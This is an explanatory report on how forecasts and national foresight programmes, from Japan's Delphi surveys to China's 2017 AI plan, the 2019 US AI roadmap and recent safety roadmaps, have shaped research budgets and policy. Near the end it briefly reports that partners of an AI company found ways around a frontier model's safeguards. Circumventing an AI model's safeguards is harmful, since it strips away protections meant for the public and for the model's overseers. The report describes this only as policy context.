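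The forecasters again graded their own predictions. The editors argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition within twelve months. This is reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether 53 per cent is impressive without a probability for each event. The editors also say they were better at predicting the technology itself, which fits Hanania's distinction.

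### What each kind of error does to a policy

Suppose a government reads a forecast that AI systems will be able to break into a well-protected company network without human help by 2030. It plans a rule that makes developers test for this ability and restrict access to any system that has it. The rule is due to take effect at the start of 2030, but the ability arrives four years earlier, at the start of 2026.

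Suppose also that each year without the rule costs the country £200 million in avoidable damage, after subtracting what companies would have spent to comply. The four-year gap then costs £800 million. An emergency rule passed in 18 months would reduce the loss to £300 million, but it might be a worse rule, because officials would be writing it in a hurry and for systems that customers had already built into their businesses. No rule could withdraw a capable system that a developer had already released for anyone to download.

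If the forecast was too optimistic about progress, the government brings the rule into force in 2026, but the capability arrives in 2030. Companies spend £50 million a year, or £200 million in total, on tests that find nothing. Tests designed for the systems of 2026 may also work poorly on those of 2030, and ministers who remember four years of needless testing may be slower to believe the next warning. If the capability never arrives, companies keep paying for tests until the rule is repealed.

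If a year without the rule costs £200 million once the capability has arrived, and a year with the rule costs £50 million before then, the government should not wait until the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. At a probability of 20 per cent, the expected cost for the year is £40 million either way (0.2 × £200 million without the rule, 0.8 × £50 million with it). Above 20 per cent, the rule is worth having. If forecasters had given a 20 per cent chance that the capability would arrive by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2030, the right date for the rule would have been 2027.

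| Rule takes effect | Cost if the capability arrives in 2026 | Cost if it arrives in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | £200m |
| 2027 | £200m | £150m |
| 2030 | £800m | None |

Most reports emphasise the median forecast, which is the right date for a policy only if acting too early and acting too late would do equal harm. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 10 per cent chance by 2027. If acting too late would do nine times as much harm as acting too early, a government should act on the 2027 date, twenty years before the median.

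Timing a rule by forecasts depends on forecasters getting small probabilities right, and the 2022 tournament suggests that they may not. A government that acted only on probabilities above 20 per cent would have ignored both the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent for the Olympiad medal and the experts' 8.6 per cent. Officials who use forecasts this way therefore also need a trigger based on test results.

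A policy on jobs can come too early even if the capability forecast is perfect. Suppose AI could do most of a payroll clerk's work in 2026, but firms took until 2034 to reorganise their offices around it. A retraining scheme timed by the capability would open eight years early and teach clerks skills that might be out of date when they needed them. The scheme should follow forecasts of adoption, which are less well tested. National employment figures would also be a poor guide if firms began by hiring fewer new clerks, because school-leavers who never got a payroll job would not appear among those who had lost one.

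## Whether national foresight changes research budgets and policy

Governments have surveyed experts about future technology for decades, largely to help decide which research to fund, but there is little evidence on whether the surveys changed those decisions. The available evidence suggests that foresight affects lists of priorities more often than it affects funding.

### Four kinds of influence

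Suppose a national Delphi survey rates the cooking robot as highly important, and a year later the research ministry puts £30 million into robotics. The two events could be connected in at least four ways.

The survey may have led officials to change the budget by moving money they had meant for something else. To show this, an evaluator would need the draft budget from before the survey, the final budget, and a record of why officials made the changes.

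Officials may instead have copied the survey's priorities into a national plan. An evaluator can check this by comparing the two texts, provided the survey came out before officials drafted the plan. The evaluator can then check the budget to see whether robotics received any extra money or was only mentioned in the plan.

People who met through the survey may also have started working together. For example, an engineer and a care-home manager from the same panel might apply for a grant that neither would have sought alone. Evidence of this would be that panel members started more first-time collaborations with each other than similar people who were not on a panel.

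Finally, the ministry may have already chosen robotics and then cited the survey to defend its choice. Only internal papers with dates on them are likely to reveal this, because a published strategy that cites the survey doesn't show whether officials read the survey before or after they decided.

### How Japan's surveys reached its national plans

Japan's foresight surveys had no formal role in policy at first. In *Shaping the Future*, an account of fifty years of Japanese foresight, Cuhls (2016) explains that the government originally wanted industry, which did most of the country's research, to share a view of long-term priorities. She finds that the surveys were moderately linked to science policy in this period and indirectly affected how research money was allocated.

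Cuhls's clearest example is the fax machine. In 1972, Japanese government ministries used the Delphi results to signal to companies that they should invest in it. She also credits the surveys with keeping earthquake prediction and prevention on the agenda when there was little seismic activity. This is less convincing, since Japan would probably have kept studying earthquakes anyway, given its history of them. Cuhls works at Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute that collaborated on two of the surveys, so she knows the programme well but is not independent of it.

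In 1995 Japan passed a law that led to a Science and Technology Basic Plan every five years. The plans structure public spending on research, which gave the surveys an obvious decision to inform. The dates in Yoda (2010), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, show how badly the first two surveys after the law fitted this purpose:

| Survey | When results were ready | Basic Plan |
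|---|---|---|
| Sixth | Second round in December 1996 | First plan, July 1996 |
| Seventh | Second round in December 2000 | Second plan, March 2001 |
| Eighth | Year to March 2005 | Third plan, March 2006 |

Experts gave their final answers to the sixth survey five months after the first plan came out. The seventh survey finished three months before the second plan, when officials had presumably written most of it. NISTEP then ran the eighth survey early so that the results would be ready for the third plan.

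In January 2001 the government also set up a council, chaired by the prime minister, to compile the plans. NISTEP created a foresight centre with a network of about 2,800 experts. It supplemented the eighth Delphi survey with a study of fast-growing research areas, a study of social needs, and scenarios written by distinguished researchers. Urashima, who works at NISTEP, writes in *Future of S&T developments contributing to Carbon neutrality* (2023) that the first seven surveys centred on technology, while the later ones have aimed to provide information for the Basic Plan.

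Even the eighth survey came after the government had chosen its broad priorities. The second plan gave priority to life sciences, information technology, the environment, and nanotechnology and materials. The third plan kept these four fields and set more detailed priorities within them. The survey could have helped with those details, but finding the same four fields in it would not show that officials had copied them from the survey.

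### What the participating experts thought

Yoda asked participants in Japanese foresight whether it had influenced policy. He worked at the institute (later renamed the Institute for Future Engineering) that ran the foresight surveys for the government, so he had little reason to play down their importance.

Yoda covered the sixth, seventh and eighth surveys and two smaller exercises from 2006 and 2007, one by NISTEP and one by the Science Council of Japan. Both smaller exercises were meant to inform Innovation 25, a long-term strategy started by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. In the summer of 2008 he interviewed two or three key participants from each exercise, but only one from the Science Council's.

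Most of the people from the Delphi surveys were disappointed. One said that Japan had a system for authorising such reports but none for using them. Another compared the Delphi report to a dictionary and said that ministries had their own studies, which were more detailed and better suited to their policy questions. A third objected that the survey concentrated on when a technology would arrive and left out how it would come about or benefit society.

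Yoda then emailed a questionnaire to as many participants as he could find and received 577 replies. Respondents rated the overall influence of their exercise on policy from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) and said whether that influence was adequate.

| Exercise | Replies | Response rate | Average rating | Thought influence inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth survey | 112 | 16% | 2.47 | 81% |
| Seventh survey | 209 | 13% | 2.57 | 81% |
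| Eighth survey | 197 | 28% | 2.70 | 77% |
| NISTEP, for Innovation 25 | 43 | 19% | 2.78 | 83% |
| Science Council, for Innovation 25 | 16 | 16% | 2.53 | 93% |

Across all five exercises, 43 per cent chose one of the two weak ratings and 16 per cent chose one of the two strong ones. The average rating rises from the sixth survey to the eighth, as one would expect if better timing had helped, but the differences are not statistically significant. Respondents also had to recall events from about twelve years earlier for the sixth survey and four years earlier for the eighth.

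The three Delphi surveys got more credit for setting research priorities than for changing yearly policy. Their average ratings were 3.2 or 3.3 for decisions on research priorities, about 3 for research funding, 2.5 or 2.6 for annual policymaking, and between 2.5 and 2.8 for new regulation.

These are opinions, and many of the respondents probably knew little about how ministries reached their decisions. When Yoda asked why the influence was low, about half of the respondents from the Delphi surveys blamed a lack of government effort, and about 60 per cent a lack of public interest. Nobody from the sixth survey blamed its timing, although it finished after the plan it might have informed.

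Yoda also found that experts in life sciences and in nanotechnology and materials saw more influence than others, and thought this was natural because the government had given those fields priority. But information technology and the environment were priority fields too, and experts in those saw no more influence than anyone else, so his explanation is incomplete at best.

He then checked whether better-informed people gave higher ratings. Respondents who had not sat on a panel and never followed what happened afterwards gave an average of 2.07, while panel members who followed it very often gave 3.14, which is still only just above the middle of the scale. Yoda concluded that a lack of information had pulled the overall average down somewhat. However, the second group had only seven members, and people who already believe that a survey matters may be more likely to follow its effects.

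### A programme that policymakers hardly knew

An evaluation of the Japanese programme in 2014 and 2015 found that it was important as a concept but no longer well known among policymakers. By then NISTEP and its predecessors had completed nine surveys and were finishing the tenth. Cuhls, drawing partly on remarks by the team that ran it, reports that the evaluation raised doubts about whether the programme would continue.

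She gives several reasons why policymakers had lost sight of the Delphi survey. Earlier surveys had reached a wide public through books and even comics, but from the eighth onwards the work was aimed increasingly at the government. Officials working on Innovation 25 used the Delphi results to write stories about future innovations, which became well known while people forgot the survey behind them. Policymakers could also find plenty of information about new technology on the internet. In the 1970s, government and universities had held most of that information, so a survey of several thousand experts gave readers information that was hard to find elsewhere.

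An official who liked one of the Innovation 25 stories may have been influenced by a survey she had never heard of. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that officials had stopped reading the programme's surveys than that the surveys had no effect. The loss of readers is still a serious problem, because officials who don't know about a survey are unlikely to ask for its results before making a decision. The programme survived, and NISTEP carried out an eleventh survey in 2019.

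### Britain's Technology Foresight programme

Britain began a national foresight programme in the 1990s. The UK Parliament's science office estimated that it cost over £6 million in staff time and consultancy, and that the time given by panel members, workshop participants and survey respondents was probably worth more than that.

In 1995 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, welcomed the programme but wanted an independent appraisal and a cost-benefit analysis before the government repeated it. Suppose, for illustration, that the participants' time was worth another £6 million, bringing the total cost to £12 million, and that the programme led funders to move £100 million from some projects to others. It would have paid for itself if the new projects were worth at least £12 million more than the ones they displaced. Evaluators would have had to compare the two sets of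 projects, because the amount of money moved does not show whether it was better spent.

Supporters also claimed benefits that would not appear in any budget. Almost three years after the launch, Stewart argued in *One, two, three* that the programme had made the world aware of how innovative British science was. A better reputation might well attract investment, but that investment would be very hard to trace to the programme.

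*Assessing the impact of the UK's evolving national foresight programme* (Georghiou, Keenan and Miles, 2010) draws on an evaluation of the programme's third cycle. It describes how, over three cycles, a broad exercise in setting priorities and building networks became a set of separate scientific projects reaching across government, on subjects such as obesity, infectious diseases and transport. Narrower projects should be easier to evaluate, since an evaluator can ask the health department what it changed after a report on obesity, while no single department is responsible for all of British technology.

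Networks may have been the main result of the earlier, broader exercises. *R&I Foresight* (Daheim, 2023), a review for the European Commission, lists new and rearranged networks, and links between fields and industries, among the effects of British foresight.

### The gap between foresight and policy instruments

Daheim warns that knowledge of foresight's effects comes from self-assessments and qualitative reviews, with little robust evaluation. Drawing on an earlier study, she sorts the effects into immediate ones, such as new networks and strategy documents, intermediate ones, such as new research programmes, and ultimate ones, such as more competitive products. In her summary, she cites countries or the EU as examples for all the immediate effects and most of the intermediate ones, including Luxembourg for new research programmes, but she gives no examples for the ultimate effects, which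 are the reason governments pay for foresight.

A government that sets a priority also needs policy instruments to carry it out, such as grants, tax breaks and regulations. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, tried to measure how well governments connect priorities to instruments. They listed the aims, foresight methods and instruments in 20 national AI strategies and scored each connection from 0 to 3. A strategy that only mentioned both a roadmap and research grants scored 1 for that pair, while one that explained how the roadmap would guide the grants scored 3.

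The research found a strong connection between roadmaps and funding, but little connection between regulation and workshops that involved a wider range of people. About 85 per cent of the strategies it examined explicitly linked economic competitiveness to research funding. Ethical aims were also common, but many strategies gave no instrument for achieving them or described one only vaguely. If these findings are right, governments have used foresight more to promote AI than to restrain it.

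The study should be read cautiously. Azin and Zandhessami call ethics the most common gap between aims and instruments, yet they list the connection between ethics and regulation among the strongest, present in 68 per cent of strategies. That percentage is also impossible for a sample of 20 strategies, since 68 per cent of 20 is 13.6. More fundamentally, they scored what governments wrote, so a strategy that explains in detail how a roadmap will guide research grants can score 3 even if the government never pays the grants.

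Their review of earlier research is more useful and gives three reasons for the gap: foresight looks decades ahead while policy runs on short cycles, the people who produce foresight often work separately from those who carry out policy, and there is no good method for turning a picture of the future into a specific grant or rule. They also cite research showing that technology foresight in several European countries significantly influenced research priorities but had little effect on regulation. Yoda's respondents saw the same difference in Japan. An AI safety roadmap that calls for new research may therefore be more likely to succeed than one that calls for new rules.

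### Conditions that make influence more likely

The two exercises for Innovation 25 had a clear client in the prime minister's own initiative, and they had a decision to inform. Everyone Yoda interviewed from the exercises thought the government's report had used the results. Denmark's Research2015 programme also had a client with power over public money, since parliament initiated it. Daheim's review describes the programme's influence on politics between 2008 and 2011 as strong.

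Timing matters because a report cannot change a decision officials have already made. *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006), which compares evaluations from Britain, Germany and Hungary, argues that foresight has to fit the cycles of the people it is meant to influence. For a yearly budget, that might mean delivering a short report every spring, even if the full survey takes two years.

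Somebody also has to be responsible for using the results, because a separate survey team finishes its job when it publishes. One of Yoda's interviewees wanted the organisation that writes the strategy to run the survey itself or work closely with those who do.

These conditions do not guarantee much influence. NISTEP's exercise for Innovation 25 had a client and good timing, but its participants rated it only 2.78 on average, and 83 per cent thought its influence inadequate. A client with money and an approaching deadline may also have already made up its mind and want a report that supports its decision. To guard against this, the client could record a provisional budget before the experts report, then publish it beside the final one and explain the differences. This would give evaluators evidence they usually lack about whether the report changed the budget.

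### Why it is hard to show cause

Funding that matches a survey's priorities can make the survey look more influential than it was. Suppose respondents rate 50 of 100 topics as important, and the ministry then funds 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the rest. If it was already funding 36 of the important topics and 14 of the others, the number funded rose by only four among the important topics and fell by four among the others. The survey's ratings mostly matched what the ministry was already funding, perhaps because the same experts advised both.

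A foresight survey and a government plan may also agree because both follow other countries' priorities. Cuhls observes that countries often copy one another's technology policies, so many fund the same research whether or not it suits them. Her main example is nanotechnology. A Japanese survey and a Japanese plan could both give it priority because the United States had done so.

Successful forecasts also do not prove that a survey influenced anyone. Yoda describes an argument that, because more than 60 per cent of the Delphi topics had been at least partly realised, the surveys must have helped bring the technologies about by giving scientists targets, which would make the forecasts self-fulfilling. But just as many topics could have been realised if the experts had predicted well and influenced nobody.

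*Evaluation of national foresight activities* concludes that nobody can fully evaluate foresight apart from its context, but a fairly simple test can still help show whether a ranked list of topics affects funding. Suppose a ministry agrees to give special consideration to the 30 highest-rated topics. Those ranked 28th to 30th will have almost the same ratings as those ranked 31st to 33rd. If the topics just above the line regularly get much more new money than those just below it, the list itself is probably the reason. Evaluators would need to combine many lists, since chance could easily explain a difference between two groups of three. They would also miss any influence that panel members had by talking to officials before the list existed.

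## What national AI plans and academic roadmaps have set in motion

In both China and the United States, scientists wrote a long-range roadmap covering AI, and the government later issued its own plans. There is little evidence that China's roadmap led to its government's plans, while the US roadmap was one of several influences on US plans.

### From the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the State Council

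In June 2009 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading state research organisation, published a report on science and technology up to 2050. More than 300 researchers and experts had worked on it for over a year. According to Faria-Fortecoëf's *Technological Revolution and China's Future-Innovation?*, they thought a technological revolution featuring green energy, artificial intelligence and sustainable development was most likely to come within 10 to 20 years, between 2019 and 2029. The forecast looks good now, especially since it came before neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests, but it was so vague that cheap solar panels alone might make it correct.

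The academy also produced a roadmap for information technology, *Information Science & Technology in China* (Lu and Li, 2015). Lu and Li expected 20 to 30 years of transformation and breakthroughs in the field and offered the book to government departments as a planning reference.

It is hard to show that officials used the Chinese Academy of Sciences' roadmap. Government planning had some influence on the roadmap, since its general report refers to an existing national science plan that ran to 2020. The documented sources of China's AI policy are government papers. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance on a campaign called "Internet Plus". A three-year AI programme followed in 2016 to help carry out that guidance, according to CSET's translation of the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. When the State Council issued a full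 AI plan in 2017, it listed both among the foundations China already had, but did not list the academy's roadmap. Scientists from the academy may still have advised on the plan, but that influence would have come from them rather than from the roadmap.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out goals for three dates:

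| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | In step with the most advanced countries | World-leading in some technologies and applications | The world's primary AI innovation centre |
| Core AI industry | Over 150bn yuan | Over 400bn yuan | Over 1tn yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1tn yuan | Over 5tn yuan | Over 10tn yuan |
| Law and ethics | First norms and rules in some areas | Initial laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

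At the exchange rate of the time, 400 billion yuan was about $59 billion. The targets for the core industry imply steady growth of 20 to 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2030. The targets for related industries imply growth of 38 per cent a year until 2025 and 15 per cent a year after that, so the planners may simply have picked round numbers.

The State Council also promised research into who bears civil and criminal responsibility for what AI systems do, and faster safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, which were closest to wide use. Developers would get a code of conduct. Regulators would supervise the design and use of algorithms and punish data abuse and privacy violations. The government would concentrate on the effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term. The only deadlines for this work are the broad ones in the table.

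The State Council also wanted the police to have better video analysis and biometric identification. It thought AI could help officials track changes in the public's thinking and so maintain social stability. These uses are hard to reconcile with the promise to protect privacy.

The State Council did not intend to pay for most of the plan. It gave the market the "dominant role" in allocating resources, left the choice of technical route largely to companies, and hoped to attract venture capital. It planned one new large research project alongside existing programmes and expected officials to use existing funds where they could. Money spent under the plan was therefore not necessarily new, as with British foresight in the 1990s.

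### How firms and local governments responded

Investors reacted at once to China's plan. Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reported that shares in one Chinese technology company, CSG Smart Science & Technology, rose by as much as 9.3 per cent. But an AI boom was already under way. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), published less than two weeks after the plan, describes investors' schedules full of meetings with chatbot start-ups and medium-sized technology firms showing off self-driving cars.

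China's ministries also moved quickly. In November 2017 the science ministry chose four companies to lead development of shared AI platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. A month later the industry ministry issued a plan for 2018 to 2020, reproduced in DigiChina's *Translation*, with metrics concrete enough to measure progress. Local governments competed to join in, and in 2018 Tianjin announced a 100 billion yuan AI fund. That is two-thirds of the national target for the whole core industry in 2020, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a budget.

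By official count, China reached its 2025 target for the core AI industry early. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, put the industry at 508 billion yuan in 2022. That figure depends on which companies the institute counted as core, and the ministry, which had a target to meet, had little reason to want a narrow count. The target for related industries is even harder to check, because almost any company that uses AI could count as related.

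China has probably also met the goal of leading the world in "some" technologies. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* quotes Michael Schiffer, a former American official, who wrote in August 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. Developers had made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Downloads measure popularity, which depends partly on price, but such a large share would be surprising for a country well behind the leaders. The legal goal for 2025 was modest, and China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI by August 2023.

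None of this shows what the plan itself achieved, because Alibaba and its rivals had strong commercial reasons to develop AI and the industry was already growing before July 2017. To isolate the plan's effect, researchers would need to compare cities or technologies that received special support with similar ones that did not.

In August 2025 the State Council added a policy known as "AI Plus", which sets targets for use instead of output. The targets are for the adoption rate of new AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Adoption is a better guide to AI's effects on jobs and public services than the size of the industry. But if a new phone with a built-in assistant counts as adoption, China could reach much of the target as people replace their old phones.

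### The American roadmap of 2019

The American roadmap began when the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research, asked the AAAI to lead a twenty-year plan. In *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, Gil and Selman (2019) describe three workshops they organised between November 2018 and January 2019. The 91 participants came from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations. More than 500 people attended a public meeting about an early version, and the organisers invited comments on drafts in March and May before publishing the roadmap in August.

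The workshops produced three research priorities:

- **Integrated intelligence** meant combining separate skills into systems with broader abilities. Researchers would also build open stores of machine-readable knowledge and study human intelligence for ideas.
- **Meaningful interaction** meant getting people and machines to work together through speech, images and emotional cues. Users would be able to correct a system's behaviour directly.
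- **Self-aware learning** meant systems that can judge how uncertain they are, learn from small amounts of data or from instruction, and understand cause and effect.

To pursue these, Gil and Selman proposed a national AI infrastructure that would include shared data, software and test facilities, and a series of research competitions. New national research centres would each support about 100 academics, 200 engineers and 500 students for ten years. Separate laboratories in places such as hospitals, homes and schools would let researchers test AI where people would use it. Gil and Selman insisted that none of the money should come out of existing research grants.

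They also pointed to foreign spending. According to the Computing Community Consortium's text, Germany had allocated 3 billion euros to AI, France 1.5 billion euros and Britain £1 billion, while China planned a national laboratory costing $1 billion a year. Other countries' plans were again used to argue for spending at home, as the Japanese computer plan of 1981 had been.

### Whether later programmes followed from it

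The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, published a call for proposals titled *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019) on 8 October 2019, two months after the roadmap appeared. Wright (2019) reported on the consortium's blog that the call offered about $120 million for up to six institutes and eight planning grants.

The call's timing fits the roadmap's recommendation of national centres, and the Computing Community Consortium (2020) says that the call cited the roadmap. An official described the connection more loosely in NSF's *Call for Proposals on the National AI Research Institutes*, writing that the call came "on the heels of" a community effort to set out a vision for AI research, but that it followed a presidential order of February 2019 and a revised federal research plan.

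The roadmap may have influenced that federal plan too. The government published the plan in June 2019, after both drafts of the roadmap but before the final version. BRAIN Initiative's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* reproduces a call for institutes that describes the plan as "informed by visioning activities in the scientific community". Federal interest in AI research predates both documents. Computing Community Consortium's *Visioning Activity* lists a federal AI research plan from 2016 and a new interagency group on AI research from June 2018, five months before the first workshop.

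The foundation had also helped to pay for the roadmap it then cited to help explain a programme, so the citation is not independent evidence that the roadmap was persuasive. The roadmap probably helped to shape the institutes and made them easier to justify, but the foundation might well have created something similar without it.

The institutes were also much smaller than the centres that Gil and Selman wanted. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year and a student $60,000, one centre would need $60 million a year for its engineers and students, or $600 million over ten years, before paying for academics or computers. If six institutes had shared the whole $120 million, each would have received $20 million, about 3 per cent of the $600 million. The Computing Community Consortium called the institutes "considerably less ambitious" than its proposal and hoped they would be a down payment.

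Other parts of the proposal also resemble programmes that exist today:

| Proposal in 2019 | Closest later programme | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| National research centres | NSF's AI institutes | About $120m in the 2019 call; $100m for five institutes and a hub in 2025 |
| Shared data, software and computing | National AI Research Resource | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students supported |
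| Laboratories for testing AI in real settings | NSF's cloud laboratories | $400m, including at least $20m from philanthropy |

The 2025 figure comes from NSF, which funded that round with the bank Capital One and the chip maker Intel. The other two recent figures come from the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). A resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since any group of academics would have asked for better access to computers. But the roadmap did reach people who could act on it. Papers released by the privacy group EPIC (2020) show that a summary was among the documents of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president.

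### The roadmap and the rise of language models

Five months after the roadmap came out, OpenAI's researchers published evidence for scaling up language models. Participants in the roadmap's workshops had largely treated language, knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities that researchers would have to learn to combine. Companies instead trained single large networks on huge amounts of text and found that one network learned several of these abilities together.

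Researchers reached some of the roadmap's goals by this unexpected route. Language models can follow instructions and learn a new task from a few examples, as participants in the workshop on self-aware learning had hoped, but only after training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

Gil and Selman also expected AI systems to be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" after twenty years. Thirteen of those years remain, and researchers still disagree about what counts as general. But researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, only eight years into the roadmap's period.

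The same insiders misjudged where progress would come from. They warned that industry would produce only limited innovations without answers to basic questions, and they expected many of those answers to come from universities. Companies then made large advances while many of the questions were still open.

If Congress had paid for the whole roadmap in 2019, much of the money would have gone to knowledge stores and modular systems, which have so far mattered less than scale. Any shared roadmap that coordinates researchers well can also lead them all into less productive work. In this case the loss might have been small, because companies were going to pay for scaling anyway and public money was arguably better spent on what they neglected. Systems that can judge their own uncertainty are still a research problem, and in August 2026 the White House listed "interpretability and control" among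 the critical areas of AI in its national security technology strategy, The Next Web reported.

### Federal research plans and their latest revision

The US government's AI research plan dates from 2016 and originally had seven strategies. The 2019 edition added an eighth, on public-private partnerships, according to FEDmanager's *White House Updates AI Strategy*. The government revised the plan again in 2023.

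In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 edition to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI". The replacement would cover federal research over the next three to five years, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). In July the administration promised a new edition in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House science office's list of releases from May to October 2026 does not include one, so the 2023 edition is apparently still the latest.

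The AI Action Plan itself has a shorter horizon. The administration called it "America's roadmap to win the race", but it is a list of 103 recommended actions for government, without a sequence of dated technical goals. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked how far agencies had got by 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published output complete | 7 | 7% |
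| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| No publicly verifiable action | 33 | 32% |

As with Japan's Delphi topics, counting partial implementation greatly raises the success rate, in this case from 7 per cent to 59 per cent. The seven completed items are all administrative outputs, such as a publication or a procurement scheme. The audit found that agencies did best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and worse where they needed construction, money from Congress or the agreement of other countries. For example, agencies had chosen federal sites for data centres, but the audit found no completed data centre that it could attribute to the plan.

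A newer report has more of the features that make influence likely. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, gave President Trump *Science: A New Golden Age*. According to Eos, a science news magazine, the report directs money towards AI, seeks closer ties with private industry and would rebuild how the government funds research. Agencies have 90 days to write action plans and must follow the report in their 2028 budget requests, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). Evaluators will then be able to compare those requests with earlier ones, although Congress decides what agencies receive.

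Spending announced after the report may not have resulted from it. The day after the report's release, the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. But according to the OECD, the president had launched that mission by executive order in November 2025, eight months before the report.

### The Kyoto Vision

In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at an annual forum in Japan. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan backs US-led Kyoto Vision for a ‘Golden Age of Science’* lists its three aims for governments. The first is to improve research institutions, for instance with long-term awards, rapid grants and prizes. The second is to give researchers better access to data, computing power, laboratories and "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced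 AI. The third is to train and support young scientists.

The signatories include Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, France or India. Kratsios led the initiative, and its aims are close to those of his July report, so it is weaker evidence that 17 governments reached the same priorities independently. It may instead show how widely one government's priorities can spread in under three months.

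dpa-AFX's *International Coalition Endorses Kyoto Vision For A Golden Age Of Science* (2026) reports a pledge by ministers to use new institutions and funding mechanisms, but mentions no amounts or deadlines. Without them, the Kyoto Vision is a statement of priorities rather than a roadmap, and nobody could say in 2030 whether a country had kept to it. A country could make it checkable by publishing how many hours of computing time its academic researchers get now and how many it intends to provide.

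Two weeks later, scientists meeting in China issued a parallel and possibly rival statement, the Beijing Science Declaration, which calls for responsible AI and for treating science as a global public good. 每经网's *《北京科学宣言》发布 形成面向2030年后全球科学发展共同主张* (2026) reported that more than 1,230 delegates from 88 countries and regions attended the meeting, held by the International Science Council. The declaration comes from scientists and scientific organisations (孙, 2026, *《北京科学宣言》发布*), so it does not bind any government.

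### Public priorities and private money

A public roadmap can steer research only to the extent that someone who follows it pays for the work or controls something the researchers need. Governments pay for little of frontier AI development. Training one leading model costs about five times what the NSF and its partners announced for five institutes and a hub in 2025. The $5 billion for the Genesis Mission is less than 1 per cent of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. This comparison is rough, because not all of that investment is for AI and the mission's money may cover several years, but correcting for this would probably not change the conclusion.

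The public share looks much larger if the count starts earlier, so a single percentage would mean little without a starting date. Gil and Selman trace American companies' success with machine learning to fundamental work in research laboratories, and governments paid for much of that work and for the education of the people who did it. But Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and its competitors scaled it up with private money, a sequence that no public roadmap planned.

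Public research also depends increasingly on what companies are willing to share. The National AI Research Resource gets its computing power, data and other support from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. A public list of priorities will not much help academics who want to study something that embarrasses a contributor or needs more computing power than the contributor is willing to provide.

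China's government has more ways to influence its companies, through local funds, state-backed investors and the licensing of AI services. But even the 2017 plan left most of the funding and many of the technical choices to the market.

Governments have more power over frontier AI when they control something other than research money, such as land, electricity connections, purchasing or the right to export. According to the Wilson Center, the American government restricted foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, after the company's partners had found ways around its safeguards. When that temporary export control took effect, officials still hadn't finished the revision of the federal AI research plan that they had begun 14 months earlier.

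## Whether safety work keeps pace with the dates in roadmaps

Governments and AI companies have set many dates for what AI should achieve and very few for making it safe. Of six prominent documents about AI's future, only Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets deadlines for specific safety measures, and Anthropic names no consequence for missing them. When companies paused AI training in 2026, they were reacting to accidents and test results.

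### What six documents promise about safety

Two of the six deal mainly with safety. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), which the company updates online, lists goals for security, safeguards against misuse, policy and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version of a list of research priorities that scientists from companies, universities and governments agreed on at meetings in 2025 and 2026.

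| Document | Dated capability milestone | Dated safety milestone | Money for safety | Outside check | Consequence if safety is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan (2017) | Partly: national position and industry size | Partly: first laws, and the ability to assess AI security, by 2025 | No amount | Supervision by regulators | None |
| American research roadmap (2019) | Yes, at 5, 10 and 15 years | Not among its recommendations | Proposed centres, some on trust and responsibility | Not among its recommendations | None |
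| US AI Action Plan (2025) | No | No | Recommends research, no amount | Government tests of some models | None |
| OpenAI's research targets (2025) | Yes: September 2026 and March 2028 | No | No amount | None at first; evaluators promised in September 2026 | General promise to slow down or stop |
| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) | A forecast only: automated research plausible from early 2027 | Yes: December 2026 to July 2027 | No amount | Reviewers for separate risk reports | None |
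| Singapore Consensus (2026) | No | No | Calls for more, no amount | Recommends independent testing | None |

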